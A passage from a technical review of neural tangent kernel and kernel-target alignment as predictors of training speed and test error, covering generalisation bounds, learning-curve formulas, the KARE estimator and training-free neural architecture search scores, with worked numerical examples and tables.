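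It can also hide real differences. If the network in the four-point example starts with an output of 0.5 everywhere, the last term is 0.25 × 8.8 = 2.2. The sum rises from 5.6 to 7.8 for (1, 1, −1, −1) and from 0.8 to 3.0 for (1, −1, 1, −1), so a sevenfold difference in initial speed shrinks to a factor of 2.6.

Deshpande and colleagues approximate δYᵀΘδY by YᵀΘY but don't say when the approximation holds. It is safe when the initial outputs are much smaller than the labels, and especially when they have little energy on the strong eigenvectors. Subtracting the initial outputs from the network's predictions throughout training also ensures that it holds.

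### A bound on test error

Arora and colleagues' best-known result concerns test error rather than speed. With high probability, the expected loss on new examples is at most

√(2YᵀK⁻¹Y/m) + O(√(log(m/(λ₀δ))/m)),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails and λ₀ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of K. The main term depends on the inverse quadratic form

YᵀK⁻¹Y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·Y)²/λᵢ,

which is large if the labels have much energy on weak eigenvectors.

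The bound relies on strict assumptions. The network has two layers with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), and gradient descent trains only the first layer, so the output weights keep their random signs. Inputs have length 1, labels lie between −1 and 1, and no two training inputs may be parallel, because that would give K a zero eigenvalue. The initial weights are small and random. The width must exceed a high power of the number of examples and of 1/λ₀, and training must run until the squared error is almost zero. The bound then covers any test loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct output and changes no faster than the output. For ±1 labels, it also covers the classification error.

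K is the infinite-width NTK of the first layer, with entries

Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ))/(2π).

The inverse form measures how far the parameters move during training. Changing the outputs by an amount a along vᵢ requires a parameter change of length a/√λᵢ, which is larger when λᵢ is small. Over all the steps of gradient descent, the total parameter change has squared length YᵀK⁻¹Y, apart from small corrections. The trained network therefore belongs to the set of networks within that distance of the starting point. Arora and colleagues bound how well this set can fit random signs (its Rademacher complexity), and a standard theorem turns that into a bound on test error.

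The bound gives reasonable results in simple cases. If the labels are a linear function β·x with ‖β‖ = 1, the inverse form is at most 9 for any number of examples, so the main term is at most √(18/m), which is 0.1 at 1,800 examples. For coin-toss labels, the expected inverse form is the trace of K⁻¹. Every diagonal entry of K is 1/2, so this trace is at least 2m, and the main term is about 2 or more. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound gives no guarantee here, which is appropriate because random labels cannot be predicted.

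Deshpande and colleagues warn that the bound may be vacuous in practice, because the networks they study are deeper and do not start from random Gaussian weights. They treat YᵀΘ⁻¹Y as an empirical score.

### Why high alignment does not make the bound small

Both quadratic forms are averages over the same distribution. Let pᵢ = (vᵢ·Y)²/‖Y‖² be the share of the label energy on vᵢ. The shares add up to 1, and

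YᵀKY/‖Y‖² = Σᵢ pᵢλᵢ,  YᵀK⁻¹Y/‖Y‖² = Σᵢ pᵢ/λᵢ.

The function 1/λ is convex, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Hence 1/(Σᵢ pᵢλᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ/λᵢ, which is

‖Y‖²/YᵀKY ≤ YᵀK⁻¹Y/‖Y‖².

For ±1 labels this means YᵀK⁻¹Y ≥ m²/YᵀKY. A small YᵀK⁻¹Y therefore implies a high YᵀKY. The converse fails because a high YᵀKY only reduces the lower bound on YᵀK⁻¹Y and does not bound it from above. The two sides are equal only if all the label energy lies on eigenvectors that share one eigenvalue.

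For example, let ‖Y‖² = 4, with 2 units of energy on each of two eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalues | YᵀKY | Floor, 16/YᵀKY | YᵀK⁻¹Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.0 | 5.6 | 2.86 | 3.1 |
| 2.79 and 0.01 | 5.6 | 2.86 | 201 |

The two kernels have the same unnormalised alignment, but the inverse form is 65 times larger for the kernel with eigenvalues 2.79 and 0.01 than for the one with 1.8 and 1.0, which would make the main term of the bound eight times larger. If the other eigenvalues are negligible, normalising by the trace leaves the alignments equal, since both pairs add up to 2.8. The Frobenius version A would then be 0.50 for the first kernel and 0.68 for the second. But A does not separate such kernels in general, because giving the second kernel another eigenvalue of 1.88, with no label energy, lowers its A to 0.50 too.

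The training curves show the same contrast. With η = 0.1 and zero initial outputs, the sum of squared errors is:

| Steps | Eigenvalues 1.8 and 1.0 | Eigenvalues 2.79 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.96 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.96 |
| 100 | below 0.0001 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.27 |

The losses are nearly the same after one step, as equal alignment implies. After that, the kernel with the eigenvalue 0.01 needs thousands of steps to fit the half of the energy that lies along its weak eigenvector.

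A little label noise produces the same situation in realistic data. If each label flips with probability p, the expected value of YᵀMY for any matrix M becomes

(1 − 2p)² YᵀMY + 4p(1 − p) tr(M).

Flipping 1% of labels lowers YᵀKY, and hence alignment, by at most 4%. But it adds 0.04 tr(K⁻¹) to the inverse form, YᵀK⁻¹Y. For Arora and colleagues' kernel, this increase is at least 0.079m, so the main term of their bound cannot fall much below 0.4 however many examples there are. The inverse form may therefore exaggerate the harm done by label noise.

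Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove the population version of the Jensen relation. They start from a bound in which the gap between training and test error grows with the RKHS norm of the target function f,

‖f‖²_Θ = Σⱼ (E[φⱼ(x)f(x)])²/λⱼ,

where the eigenfunctions φⱼ extend the eigenvectors from the sample to all inputs. This is the inverse form for a whole population. Estimating it is hard because it depends on the smallest eigenvalues, so they relate it to α(f) = E[f(x)Θ(x, x′)f(x′)], the population version of unnormalised alignment:

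‖f‖²_Θ ≥ ‖f‖⁴/α(f),

where ‖f‖² is the average of f(x)². They conclude that high alignment is a good proxy for a small norm. The lemma supports only the reverse inference, that low alignment forces a large norm. If the target is itself an eigenfunction, the two sides are equal and the proxy is perfect. A target that jumps from −1 to +1 in the middle of the data is the opposite extreme. With a continuous kernel, every function of finite norm is continuous, so this target's norm is infinite even if its alignment is high.

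Deshpande and colleagues derive the Jensen relation correctly and say they expect the two forms to be correlated, which is reasonable. But they then make a similar unsupported inference, writing that a large YᵀΘY "implies better generalization".

### What determines the test error

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, by Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, gives a formula for the average squared error of kernel ridge regression, rather than a bound, which can be far above the actual error. They derive the formula with the replica method of statistical physics, which is not rigorous but often gives accurate results.

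For large samples, λᵢ/m approaches a fixed number μᵢ, the kernel's eigenvalue for the population, and pᵢ approaches the share of the target's power on the matching eigenfunction. The ridge penalty γ and the number of examples m set a threshold τ, the positive solution of

τ = γ/m + (τ/m) Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + τ).

For a target with average square 1 and no label noise, the expected test error is

D Σᵢ pᵢ (τ/(μᵢ + τ))²,  with D = 1/(1 − (1/m) Σᵢ (μᵢ/(μᵢ + τ))²).

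A component with μᵢ far above τ adds almost nothing to the error because the method has learned it, while one with μᵢ far below τ adds its whole share. More examples lower τ, so the method learns components in order of their eigenvalues, largest first. The factor D, which is at least 1, accounts for how predictions vary between training sets.

The table compares how much a unit of power on each kind of eigenfunction adds to the alignment, the inverse form and the test error. The kernel has one eigenvalue of 0.4, twenty of 0.02 and two thousand of 0.0001, and there is no ridge penalty.

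| Eigenvalue | Alignment | Inverse form | Test error, 100 examples | Test error, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.00004 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.014 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.15 | 0.52 |

Two targets can have the same alignment with a kernel but very different test errors. Suppose one target has all its power on the eigenvalues of 0.02, so its alignment Σᵢ pᵢμᵢ is 0.02. The other has 5% of its power on the eigenvalue 0.4 and 95% on the eigenvalues of 0.0001, so its alignment is also 0.02. Normalising the alignment doesn't distinguish them, because the kernel is the same. With 100 examples, the first target has a test error of 0.014, while the second has a test error of 1.10, which is worse than always predicting 0.

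Alignment is misleading here because it weights power on the eigenvalue 0.4 twenty times as heavily as power on 0.02, although 100 examples are enough to learn both. The inverse form penalises weak eigenvalues too heavily. Its penalty grows without limit as the eigenvalue shrinks, but a component that the method fails to learn adds only about its share of the power to the test error.

Canatar and colleagues summarise the distribution with the cumulative power C(k), the share of the target's power on the k strongest eigenfunctions. If one target's curve is at least as high as another's at every k, its error, relative to total power, is lower at every sample size, because moving power from a weaker eigenfunction to a stronger one always lowers the sum in the formula. The same move raises YᵀKY and lowers the inverse form, so all these measures rank the two targets the same way as long as the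 curves do not cross. The curves do cross in the example, where the target with 5% of its power on the strongest eigenfunction has the higher curve at k = 1, but the other target's curve has reached 100% by k = 21.

In experiments with the NTK of a two-layer network, the theory closely matched the error on two handwritten-digit tasks, telling 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but cumulative power rose faster and error fell faster for 0s and 1s. However, Canatar and colleagues applied the formula using eigenfunctions and target power computed from a large labelled dataset, so the theory explains a learning curve better than it forecasts one from a small sample.

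Label noise with variance σ² adds (D − 1)σ² to the error, which can make the error rise with more data. Suppose 100 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, so that every target the kernel can express has the same alignment. With σ² = 0.1 and no ridge penalty, the error is 0.6 with 50 examples, 1.0 with 90 and 0.1 with 200. A larger ridge penalty flattens this peak in the error. Alignment has no term for the noise, the ridge penalty or the sample size, so it cannot predict this curve.

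Statisticians describe the tail of the distribution with a single exponent, s, which measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews results that assume μⱼ falls like j^(−β) and Σⱼ pⱼ/μⱼˢ is finite, where s = 1 corresponds to a finite RKHS norm. With noisy labels and a well-chosen stopping time, the test error falls roughly like m^(−sβ/(sβ+1)). For β = 2, ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 3.2 if s = 0.5 and 5.6 if s = 1.5. Moving a little energy among the top few eigenvectors can change YᵀKY greatly without changing s.

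### Estimating test error from the training set

Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, found a way to estimate the error without knowing the population. They derive essentially the same formula from random matrix theory and call τ the signal capture threshold. They also show that the test error is approximately the training error multiplied by (mτ/γ)², and that 1/tr((K + γI)⁻¹) is a good estimate of τ. Together these give the kernel alignment risk estimator (KARE):

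KARE = m Yᵀ(K + γI)⁻²Y / (tr((K + γI)⁻¹))².

The formula is the same as generalised cross-validation, a much older method for choosing the ridge penalty. For the four-point kernel it gives:

| Labels | Training error, γ = 1 | KARE, γ = 1 | Training error, γ → 0 | KARE, γ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.07 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.69 | 1.94 | 0 | 3.21 |

A KARE above 1 indicates a larger error than predicting 0 everywhere would give. Because this kernel treats all four points alike, KARE here equals the squared error from predicting each point from the other three. Unlike alignment, KARE is on the same scale as the error and changes with the ridge penalty.

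Jacot and colleagues describe classical kernel alignment as taking very little computation to optimise but "not a risk estimator", partly because it is insensitive to small eigenvalues. They tested KARE on images of 7s and 9s and on the Higgs particle-physics dataset, using three families of kernel and a range of widths and ridge penalties, and it followed the measured test error closely. With only 200 digit images, KARE and four-fold cross-validation both found the width and penalty with the lowest test error. The proofs assume that the kernel's features behave like Gaussian variables, and their error terms become large as the ridge penalty approaches zero. KARE takes about as much computation as fitting kernel ridge regression once, so it is slower than alignment.

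Training error alone has little power to predict test error, since a kernel matrix without zero eigenvalues can fit any labels if the penalty is small enough. Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, but it does not refute KARE. As the penalty shrinks, KARE's correction factor grows as fast as the training error falls, and the table shows that KARE still separates the two labellings when both training errors are zero.

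Their own analysis avoids the Gaussian assumption and explains why eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are hard to learn from. It treats the kernel matrix as a perturbed copy of the matrix from an ideal training set of the same size. If the perturbation has operator norm 0.1 and the nearest other eigenvalue is 0.8 away, an eigenvector can rotate by at most about 7 degrees. If another eigenvalue is within 0.1, the theorem gives no limit. Small eigenvalues usually lie close together, so when the labels lie along their eigenvectors, the method has to rely on patterns that would look different in another sample.

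The resulting bound improves with larger eigenvalues, wider gaps between them and more stable eigenvectors. In experiments with artificial targets, Liu and colleagues found that test error rose as the target moved from the strongest eigenvectors to the weakest. The ideal training set is unknown in practice, so the bound is mainly useful as an explanation. Liu and colleagues also conclude that the ridge penalty helps only slightly, and only for targets along weak eigenvectors. The penalty is more useful than this when labels are noisy, because it removes peaks like the one in the example with 100 equal eigenvalues.

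### Predicting the spectrum from the data

All these methods start from a kernel matrix and its eigenvectors. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replace both with an approximate formula. It applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, such as the Gaussian kernel and the NTK of an infinitely wide fully connected network.

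The first step is to find the principal directions of the inputs and the variance sᵢ along each one. The approximate eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials (polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution) in the coordinates along these directions. To get the eigenvalue of a polynomial of degree k, we raise the variance of each coordinate to the power of that coordinate's degree, then multiply the results together and by a constant cₖ that depends on the kernel. For example, if two directions have variances 0.5 and 0.1, the linear patterns have eigenvalues 0.5c₁ and 0.1c₁, and the product of the two coordinates has eigenvalue 0.05c₂. On this account, labels are well aligned when they depend on the inputs through simple functions of the directions in which the data vary most.

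Karkada and colleagues estimate the target's power on each polynomial from the labels and put the results into the learning-curve formula. The predictions required no kernel matrix and matched kernel regression on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. They prove the approximation only for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, so its success on images, which are not Gaussian, is an empirical finding. The formula does not cover a convolutional network's kernel because that kernel lacks the required symmetry.

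### Do real labels follow a simple law?

Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, measured label energy across the spectrum of the NTK. For fully connected and convolutional networks on several image datasets, they found

(vᵢ·Y)² ∝ λᵢ²

for all but the top few eigenvalues, both before and during training. For the residual, the energy was proportional to λᵢ instead. The initial outputs therefore had much more energy on the weak eigenvectors than the labels did, so replacing δY by Y is riskiest for anything that depends on those eigenvectors. Each measurement used batches of 100 examples, and the plots average over 500 batches.

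The proposed explanation is that similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Two inputs separated by a small angle θ produce an eigenvalue λ of order θ, whose eigenvector takes the difference between the two labels. If the labels change smoothly, that difference is of order θ and its energy is of order θ², or λ². This is only an upper limit on the energy, since two images of the same class have identical labels and a difference of 0. The theorem also covers just one eigenvalue for a close pair, not most of the spectrum. The same argument applied to smooth initial outputs would predict that the residual's energy also scales as λ², so it doesn't explain the observed scaling of λ.

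The law for the residual leads to a better account of training speed. Older bounds allow the loss to fall as slowly as (1 − ηλ_min)ᵗ, the rate of the weakest component, which is almost flat for real data. If instead (vᵢ·δY)² ≈ cλᵢ for every i, the dynamics give

½L_t ≈ (c/2) tr((I − ηK)²ᵗK).

This curve closely follows the measured loss for a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. However, the theorem requires the law to hold for the top eigenvalues too, and the measurements depart from it there. The required width also still grows as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks.

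If the eigenvalues fall like i^(−q), reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of ε^(−q/(q−1)) steps, up to a logarithm, when that is smaller than the old estimate of m^q, where m is the number of examples. With q = 2 and 1,000 examples, a loss of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constants. For a loss of 0.0001, the new estimate is no better than the old one.

Marreddy and Liu also apply the label law to Arora and colleagues' bound. If (vᵢ·Y)² = cλᵢ², then

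YᵀK⁻¹Y = Σᵢ cλᵢ = c tr(K),

and they conclude that the test loss is O(tr(K)/m). This drops the square root in the original bound and treats c as a constant. For inputs of length 1, tr(K)/m is 1/2 at every sample size, so the stated bound never improves with more data.

The constant does depend on the sample size. The label energies add up to m, so cΣᵢλᵢ² = m and

c = m/‖K‖_F².

If q̄ is the average squared entry of K, then ‖K‖_F² = m²q̄ and c = 1/(mq̄). The inverse form is therefore 1/(2q̄), which stays bounded as m grows, and the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound becomes 1/√(mq̄). This term is 0.1 when q̄ = 0.01 and m = 10,000 examples. The corrected result is better than the stated one because it falls like 1/√m, but it still assumes that the law covers the whole spectrum. The top eigenvalues dominate ‖K‖_F², so a different constant may fit the rest, and batches of a single size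 cannot show how that constant changes with m.

An exact label law would also make alignment useless for comparing tasks. Substituting the law into the definition gives

A = Σᵢλᵢ³/(Σᵢλᵢ²)^(3/2),

which contains no labels at all, so every task on the same inputs would score the same. The differences in alignment between real tasks must therefore come from departures from the law, and mostly from the top few eigenvectors, which contribute most to YᵀKY.

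## Does a network's alignment before training predict how well it will learn?

An ordinary network's kernel changes during training, so the formulas for linearised networks may not hold for it. Alignment at initialisation still ranks tasks well by how hard they are for a given network to learn. It is much less reliable for ranking networks by their accuracy after training on a given task, which is the ranking people need when choosing an architecture.

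### Relabelling the same images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the ranking of tasks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs. They computed an untrained network's NTK matrix on all the photographs. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every image, and the signs of these numbers give the labels for a two-class task. The unnormalised alignment of the eigenvector itself, averaged over pairs, is its eigenvalue, so the tasks should get steadily harder for the linearised network as the eigenvalue decreases.

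The cosine between an eigenvector and its signs is about 0.78, so taking signs leaves about 61% of the label energy on the intended eigenvector and spreads the rest over others.

The experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a larger one (ResNet18). Each network and its linearised version trained for 100 passes through the data. Validation accuracy fell as the eigenvalue shrank, for both the networks and their linearised versions. With smaller eigenvalues, the networks also needed more steps to reach a training loss of 0.01, and their parameters moved further from their starting values. Accuracy still fell with the eigenvalue when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues changed the optimiser, and when they repeated the test with the two smaller networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

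Theory predicts this order for the linearised networks but does not guarantee it for ordinary ones, so it is informative that the ordinary networks follow it too. However, these tasks cover a far wider range of alignments than natural labels do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that large differences in alignment predict difficulty, but weaker evidence that alignment can predict which of two natural tasks with similar scores is harder.

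Computing the ResNet18 kernel matrix took up to 32 hours on four GPUs, while training the network took about 40 minutes on one. Scoring a single given labelling is much faster because it does not require the matrix.

### Linear tasks in different directions

In their other experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used tasks that a single flat boundary solves. Each task has a direction u in input space. An input's coordinate along u equals its label, +1 or −1, and its coordinates in all other directions are random noise. These tasks would be equally hard for a method that treated all directions alike, but for convolutional networks the difficulty depends on u. A network's neural anisotropy directions, a term from earlier work, are these directions sorted from easiest to hardest.

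Alignment gives a way to compute them. For the target u·x and Gaussian inputs, the unnormalised alignment is

α = ‖E[∇_θ f(x) (x·u)]‖².

Stein's lemma states that for standard Gaussian inputs, the average of x times a function equals the average of the function's gradient. Applying it here gives

α = ‖Mu‖²,

where M is the average matrix of mixed second derivatives of the output, with one row per parameter and one column per input coordinate. The singular vectors of M, sorted by singular value, are then the predicted anisotropy directions. For example, if f(x) = 3θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, M has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The alignment is 9 for a target along the first coordinate and 1 for a target along the second.

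When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10,000 examples for each direction, the networks were more accurate along directions with higher predicted alignment. The prediction was approximate, because the theorem covers the numerical target u·x and not its sign, and because they computed M only at the origin instead of averaging over inputs.

### Networks against their linearised versions

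Although a network and its linearised version agree on which tasks are harder, alignment does not predict which of the two will be more accurate:

| Tasks | More accurate model |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eigenvector labels | Linearised version |
| MNIST, eigenvector labels, LeNet | Changes near the 500th eigenvector |
| Linear tasks along anisotropy directions | Network |
| CIFAR-10, first five classes against the other five | Network, mainly with large training sets |

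The linearised version's better result on the eigenvector labels is surprising, because earlier comparisons on standard image tasks had found linearised networks much worse. These labels come from the linearised version's kernel, which may help it, but the anisotropy directions come from the same kernel, and the ordinary network did clearly better on those.

On the task with five classes on each side, some networks had a large advantage over their linearised versions, but mostly when the training set was large. With few examples, a network can fit the data without moving its parameters far, so the first-order approximation stays accurate and the two models behave alike. For ResNet18, part of the gap may come from batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over a batch of examples. The linearised version kept the batch normalisation parameters at their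 initial values, which effectively switched off those layers.

The gap does little harm when one network faces many tasks, as long as it preserves their order. When comparing networks, it can reverse the order, because each network has its own gap. The task with five classes on each side gives an example. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues projected the labels onto the 50 strongest eigenvectors of each untrained network's NTK matrix and measured the length of the projection as a share of the labels' full length:

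| Network | Projection before training | Test accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0% | 67.6% |
| LeNet | 25.8% | 75.0% |
| ResNet18 | 22.7% | 81.4% |

Of the three networks, the one whose initial kernel fitted the labels worst became the most accurate. That is too few networks to establish a rule, but a selection score should rank the most accurate network highest, and alignment before training ranked it lowest.

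### Searching for architectures without training

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layers and connections. Training every candidate usually takes too much computation, so researchers have proposed many scores that need only one or a few passes through an untrained network. They test these scores on benchmarks of already trained architectures. NAS-Bench-101 has 423,000 architectures with their accuracies on CIFAR-10. NAS-Bench-201 has 15,625, with accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. NDS contains about 1,000 architectures from each of several search spaces, including DARTS, ENAS, NASNet and Amoeba.

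The usual measure of success is Kendall's τ, the share of architecture pairs that the score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A τ of 0.3 means that the score ranks 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Mok, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, tested three NTK scores on 1,000 architectures from each space:

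- the Frobenius norm of Θ;
- the mean of Θ's entries;
- the negative condition number, −λ_max/λ_min, which is high when the weakest component of the error shrinks almost as fast as the strongest.

None of these scores uses the labels. The Frobenius norm is the part of the denominator of A that depends on the kernel, and the mean entry is proportional to the unnormalised alignment for a labelling that puts every example in one class. The argument for the Frobenius norm is also weak. A large λ_min guarantees fast training, and the norm is an upper bound on λ_min, but a large norm does not guarantee a large λ_min. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 has a norm of about 100 but a λ_min of 0.01.

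Earlier evidence for these scores came only from NAS-Bench-201, and Mok and colleagues reproduced the published correlations of the mean entry and the condition number there. In the other spaces the correlations were much lower. The last column of the table gives τ for their own score, label-gradient alignment (LGA), which they measured after one epoch of training, meaning one pass through the training data:

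| Space | Frobenius norm | Mean entry | Negative condition number | LGA after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | −0.022 | −0.023 | 0.094 | 0.308 |
| DARTS | 0.234 | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.408 |
| ENAS | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.162 | 0.416 |
| NASNet | −0.073 | −0.075 | 0.146 | 0.357 |
| Amoeba | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.013 | 0.396 |

The scores at initialisation also depended on details that have little to do with the architecture. Drawing the initial weights from a plain Gaussian distribution reduced τ on NAS-Bench-201 to almost zero for the Frobenius norm and the mean entry, although NTK theory assumes Gaussian weights. No single way of handling batch normalisation suited all three scores.

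LGA is a form of kernel-target alignment. It centres Θ and the ±1 label matrix by subtracting from each the mean of all its entries, then takes the cosine between the centred matrices. Cortes and colleagues rejected this kind of centring. Mok and colleagues justify LGA by the inequality between alignment and the RKHS norm. They infer from it that LGA correlates positively with accuracy, but the inequality does not imply this.

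The table overstates LGA's advantage because LGA was computed after an epoch of training and the other scores before any. It also omits validation accuracy after the same epoch, the obvious alternative once training has begun. On NAS-Bench-201, LGA's correlation with final accuracy rose steadily over ten epochs of training, so LGA was least informative before training.

LGA measured after a few epochs worked reasonably well for shortening a search. Picking the best of 100 random architectures by LGA after five epochs gave 94.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 5,400 GPU-seconds, while conventional random search reached 93.63% in 216,000 GPU-seconds. The best architecture in the space has 94.37%. Because the top accuracies are so close together, search results do little to distinguish a good selection score from a mediocre one.

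### Finding bad architectures and finding the best

NAS-Bench-201 also makes ranking look easier than it is in a realistic search. Mok and colleagues sampled 200 of its weak architectures, which averaged 11.55% accuracy on a ten-class task, barely above chance. A score that only separates networks that can learn from those that can't will still rank many pairs in this space correctly. When Mok and colleagues compared only architectures from the same tenth of the accuracy ranking, the correlations for most tenths varied greatly from one sample to another.

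*Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) argues that noisy scores are still useful because a search mainly uses them to discard very poor candidates, and any positive correlation is enough for that. This is reasonable for a first filter, but not when the score is used to make the final choice. In a comparison in *GradAlign for Training-free Model Performance Inference* (Li and Guo, 2024), a score that combines the NTK condition number with a count of linear regions had a τ of 0.377 on CIFAR-100, but the architecture it ranked highest had an accuracy of 1%, which is chance for 100 classes.

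### Scores that ignore the labels

*NASI* (Shu, Cai and colleagues, 2021) scores a network by the trace of its initial NTK matrix, which is the sum of the squared lengths of the examples' gradients. The score comes from a bound on training loss that falls as the matrix's average eigenvalue rises. The bound does not improve after the first training step and does not cover test error. *NASI* also caps the trace, because very large gradients make training unstable at the usual learning rate.

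The trace version of alignment divides by this quantity, so NASI rewards exactly what that normalisation removes. For speed, the algorithm approximates the trace using the gradient of the loss, which does involve labels, but replacing the true labels with random ones hardly changed the scores (the correlation was close to 1). The architectures it chose in the DARTS space performed equally well whether the search used real or random inputs:

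| Search used | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| True images and labels | 2.95% |
| Random labels | 2.90% |
| Random inputs | 2.97% |

Shu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since an architecture found on one dataset should transfer to others. It also means the score cannot identify an architecture suited to a particular task. The score measures a general property of the network, and Shu and colleagues note that networks with more parameters usually have a larger trace.

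*Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Dai and colleagues, 2022) compared the trace with three other scores based on gradients at initialisation and found that all four were highly correlated with one another. Higher scores went with lower test error on NAS-Bench-201 (τ between 0.39 and 0.47), but with higher error on NAS-Bench-101 (τ between −0.15 and −0.31).

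Combining the trace with the condition number raised τ from −0.21 to 0.23 on NAS-Bench-101 and from 0.39 to 0.51 on NAS-Bench-201. But Shu, Dai and colleagues tuned the constants in the combined formula with hundreds of rounds of optimisation, so the improvement is not evidence that a score can work this well without trained networks.

### Do gradients of the same class agree?

Li and Guo's GradAlign uses the labels and is closer to alignment. The idea is that training is faster when examples pull the parameters in the same direction. If two examples have loss gradients of length 1 at an angle β, a gradient step with a small enough learning rate η lowers their total loss by at least

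η(1 + cos β).

This is 2η for parallel gradients and zero for opposite ones. The form given here corrects an error in the cosine term of the printed theorem. For squared error, the squared length of the summed loss gradients is δYᵀΘδY, so GradAlign starts from the same quantity as Deshpande and colleagues' estimate of training speed.

Unlike that quantity, it keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and compares only examples of the same class, because comparing different classes worked less well in Li and Guo's tests. The main version, GradAlign-I, averages the inner product between the signs of each example's gradient and the signs of its class's mean gradient.

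The table gives τ for GradAlign-I and three other measures. NASWOT compares which units are active for different inputs and needs no labels. Synflow needs no data. The third measure, in the last column, is the length of the loss gradient.

| Space | GradAlign-I | NASWOT | Synflow | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.287 | 0.244 | 0.254 | −0.207 |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 0.633 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.464 |
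| DARTS | 0.545 | 0.462 | 0.299 | 0.228 |
| ENAS | 0.444 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.056 |
| NASNet | 0.306 | 0.278 | 0.019 | −0.078 |
| Amoeba | 0.274 | 0.187 | −0.053 | −0.113 |

GradAlign-I has the highest correlation in every row, and all its correlations are positive, so the agreement between gradients carries information that their length does not. But its lead over NASWOT, which uses no labels, is small, which suggests that the labels add little. On NAS-Bench-101, another label-free score, Zen-NAS, did better than all of these, with a τ of 0.395.

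GradAlign-I also partly measures network size. An inner product of signs is a sum over all parameters, so if 60% of the signs agree, a network with 1 million parameters scores 200,000 and one with 10 million scores 2 million. Li and Guo did not compare their score with parameter count.

### Parameter count as a baseline

Training-free scores are now routinely compared with network size, and they often predict no better. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, conclude that no single score reliably beats the number of parameters or arithmetic operations both in search spaces where the wiring varies and in those where only the width varies. Scores that track size do well when width varies and poorly when wiring varies, and scores that track structure do the reverse. *FENAS* (2026) likewise describes each score's reliability as highly dependent on the dataset and search space. Parameter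 count and operation count are nearly interchangeable as baselines, with a correlation of 0.996 on NAS-Bench-201 according to *ZAPS* (2026).

Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that Synflow is essentially a smooth parameter count. If so, the Synflow results in the table can serve as a rough substitute for the missing parameter-count baseline. GradAlign-I is only slightly ahead of Synflow on the two NAS-Bench spaces but far ahead on the NDS spaces, so GradAlign-I probably measures more than network size.

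CoRA-NAS combines the rankings from five measures that don't use the task's labels: parameter count, Synflow, a measure based on activations, and estimates of how expressive and how trainable the untrained network is. On NAS-Bench-201, the combined ranking's Spearman correlation with accuracy averaged 0.927. Spearman's coefficient, which compares rank positions, usually gives higher values than τ. When only the width varied, the combined ranking did not beat parameter count.

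Yang and colleagues then trained about 6% of the architectures for a few epochs and used their early learning curves to correct the whole ranking, which took about 1% of the compute needed for full training. The corrected ranking had a Spearman correlation between 0.715 and 0.946 in all four vision spaces they tested, but the correlation remained weak on a space of recurrent networks for language. Like LGA's improvement after an epoch, this suggests that a little training supplies information that scores at initialisation lack.

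### Why networks are harder to compare than tasks

When we compare one network across many tasks, only the labels change, but different networks on the same task differ in the scale of their kernels and in how fast those kernels change during training.

The simplest way two networks with the same alignment can differ is in the scale of their kernels. For example, one network has the four-point kernel K from the first section, and a second has kernel 10K because its gradients are √10 times longer. With labels (1, 1, −1, −1), normalised alignment is the same for both networks, A = 0.534. At a learning rate of 0.05, one step of the linearised dynamics leaves 93% of the first network's residual and 30% of the second's. At a learning rate of 0.5, one step leaves 30% of the first network's residual but makes the second's six times larger, and the second network's training diverges. Unnormalised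 alignment is higher for the second network at both learning rates.

*Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior* (2026) likewise notes that a high CKA value means two kernels have nearly the same shape, but that training also depends on their scale.

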